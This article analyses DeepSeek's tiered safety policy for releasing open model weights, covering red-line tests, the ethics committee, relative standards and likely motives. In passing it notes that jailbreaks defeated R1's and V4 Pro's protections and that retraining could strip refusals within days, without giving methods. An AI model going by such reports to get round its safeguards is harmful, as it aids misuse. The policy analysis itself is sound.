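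DeepSeek could still offer Heron through its app if the app's filters and monitoring reduced the risk enough. Before releasing the weights, it would test Heron without those filters and estimate how much harm hackers could do with a private copy. If the remaining risk was well below the red line, DeepSeek would record the margin and ask the ethics committee for approval. It would then publish a statement with the model, describing the risks it had evaluated and its reasons for the release.

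If the risk was too high, DeepSeek could postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. Retraining Heron to be worse at hacking would probably also make it worse at ordinary programming. Many customers want DeepSeek's models for programming, so the policy would then start to hurt its business.

Now suppose DeepSeek waits a year. The leading closed model reaches 90 in cyberattacks, and another company releases an open model that scores 75. Heron's hacking ability hasn't changed and it still scores 72, but it is now L1 in every domain, so DeepSeek can release it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

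### Does this answer the complaint about R1?

DeepSeek's response largely addresses the central concern, its carelessness about misuse of the weights. The company now promises to test each model in the form a wrongdoer would have, before release, when the results can still change the decision.

It's hard to say which tier R1 would have fallen into. But in any tier, DeepSeek would have had to test R1 without the filter first, and would probably have learned in January 2025 that jailbreaks worked most of the time, a result it reported in September.

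The policy doesn't apply to R1 or to any other model that DeepSeek has already released. It also addresses only the misuse argument. Nothing in the four domains would stop DeepSeek from storing users' data in China or training a model to recite the official position on Taiwan.

The biggest weakness of DeepSeek's rules is that their standard is relative. As with Reflection AI's marginal-risk approach, every developer can point to a rival's model that people can already download. Once any company with laxer rules releases a stronger model, DeepSeek's rules become easier to satisfy.

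This is already a practical problem in biology. In Reflection AI's test on work with dangerous pathogens, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored nearly twice the expert baseline but slightly below GLM-5.2, so it would be rated L1 on that test alone. A standard based on what the model could help someone do might well put it in a higher tier.

V4 Pro would also get the lightest treatment. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open models in every area it tested. That would apparently make the model L1 in all of them, even though jailbreaks defeated many of its protections. V4 Pro would still have to pass the standard assessment, but the value of that assessment depends on how strictly DeepSeek defines a pass.

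The policy relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews points out. This isn't unreasonable, because nobody knows what score on a biology test makes a model dangerous, and Anthropic's decisions about its own thresholds also involve a good deal of judgement. But outsiders can't check the judgement of DeepSeek's experts and have to take it on trust. The company must record its safety margin for an L3 model internally but doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis, so outsiders would have to rely on the shorter statement released with the model.

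Another gap is that the unfiltered test shows only what a model does as released, not what it does after retraining. None of the press accounts of the policy mentions DeepSeek trying to retrain a model to stop refusing. Without such a test, DeepSeek could approve a model because it refuses well, and people could then remove the refusals within days. Testing ability as well as willingness helps, since a model that knows little about hacking isn't much of a threat even if retraining makes it willing to help.

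Nobody outside DeepSeek enforces any of this. Yicai's Chinese edition doubted whether companies would keep such promises when safety conflicted with their commercial interests. The first real test will come when DeepSeek badly wants to release a model that, by its own analysis, it shouldn't. That may take a while. CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, and a model that far behind is unlikely to reach L3 in many domains.

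### What prompted the change?

DeepSeek's own explanation, in a passage quoted by the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, is that models have become much more capable and that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced ones could cause systemic harm. This is plausible, since that reason was much weaker in January 2025, when R1 solved few hacking tasks and probably gave little help with biological weapons.

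Outside pressure may also have contributed. DeepSeek issued the policy about six weeks after the US government published its order removing the company's products from civilian agencies, and a week after Concordia AI's evaluation appeared. But a 12-page policy with a new committee probably took longer than a week to prepare, and perhaps longer than six. The order was mostly about data and possible malware, which the policy doesn't address, so the policy seems an unlikely way to try to get the order lifted.

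Chinese rules explain part of the policy's form better than they explain its timing. China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology require review committees to have at least seven members, the same minimum as in DeepSeek's policy. China's rules for public AI services mostly concern forbidden content, and none is known to have required DeepSeek to sort its models into tiers before releasing weights.

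ChinaTechNews reports that the policy also refers to the red lines in a voluntary Chinese standard, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI also tested DeepSeek's model for a fee. That isn't necessarily improper, and few organisations in China have the expertise, but it would be better if DeepSeek also hired evaluators who had no part in writing the standard.

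DeepSeek may also have wanted a policy that European customers and regulators would recognise. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice for such models names nearly the same four domains.

Other developers were taking similar steps. Stan reported that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. In the same month, OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model until January, according to Yicai's Chinese edition. A company that had published nothing by December would have looked increasingly unusual, in China and abroad.
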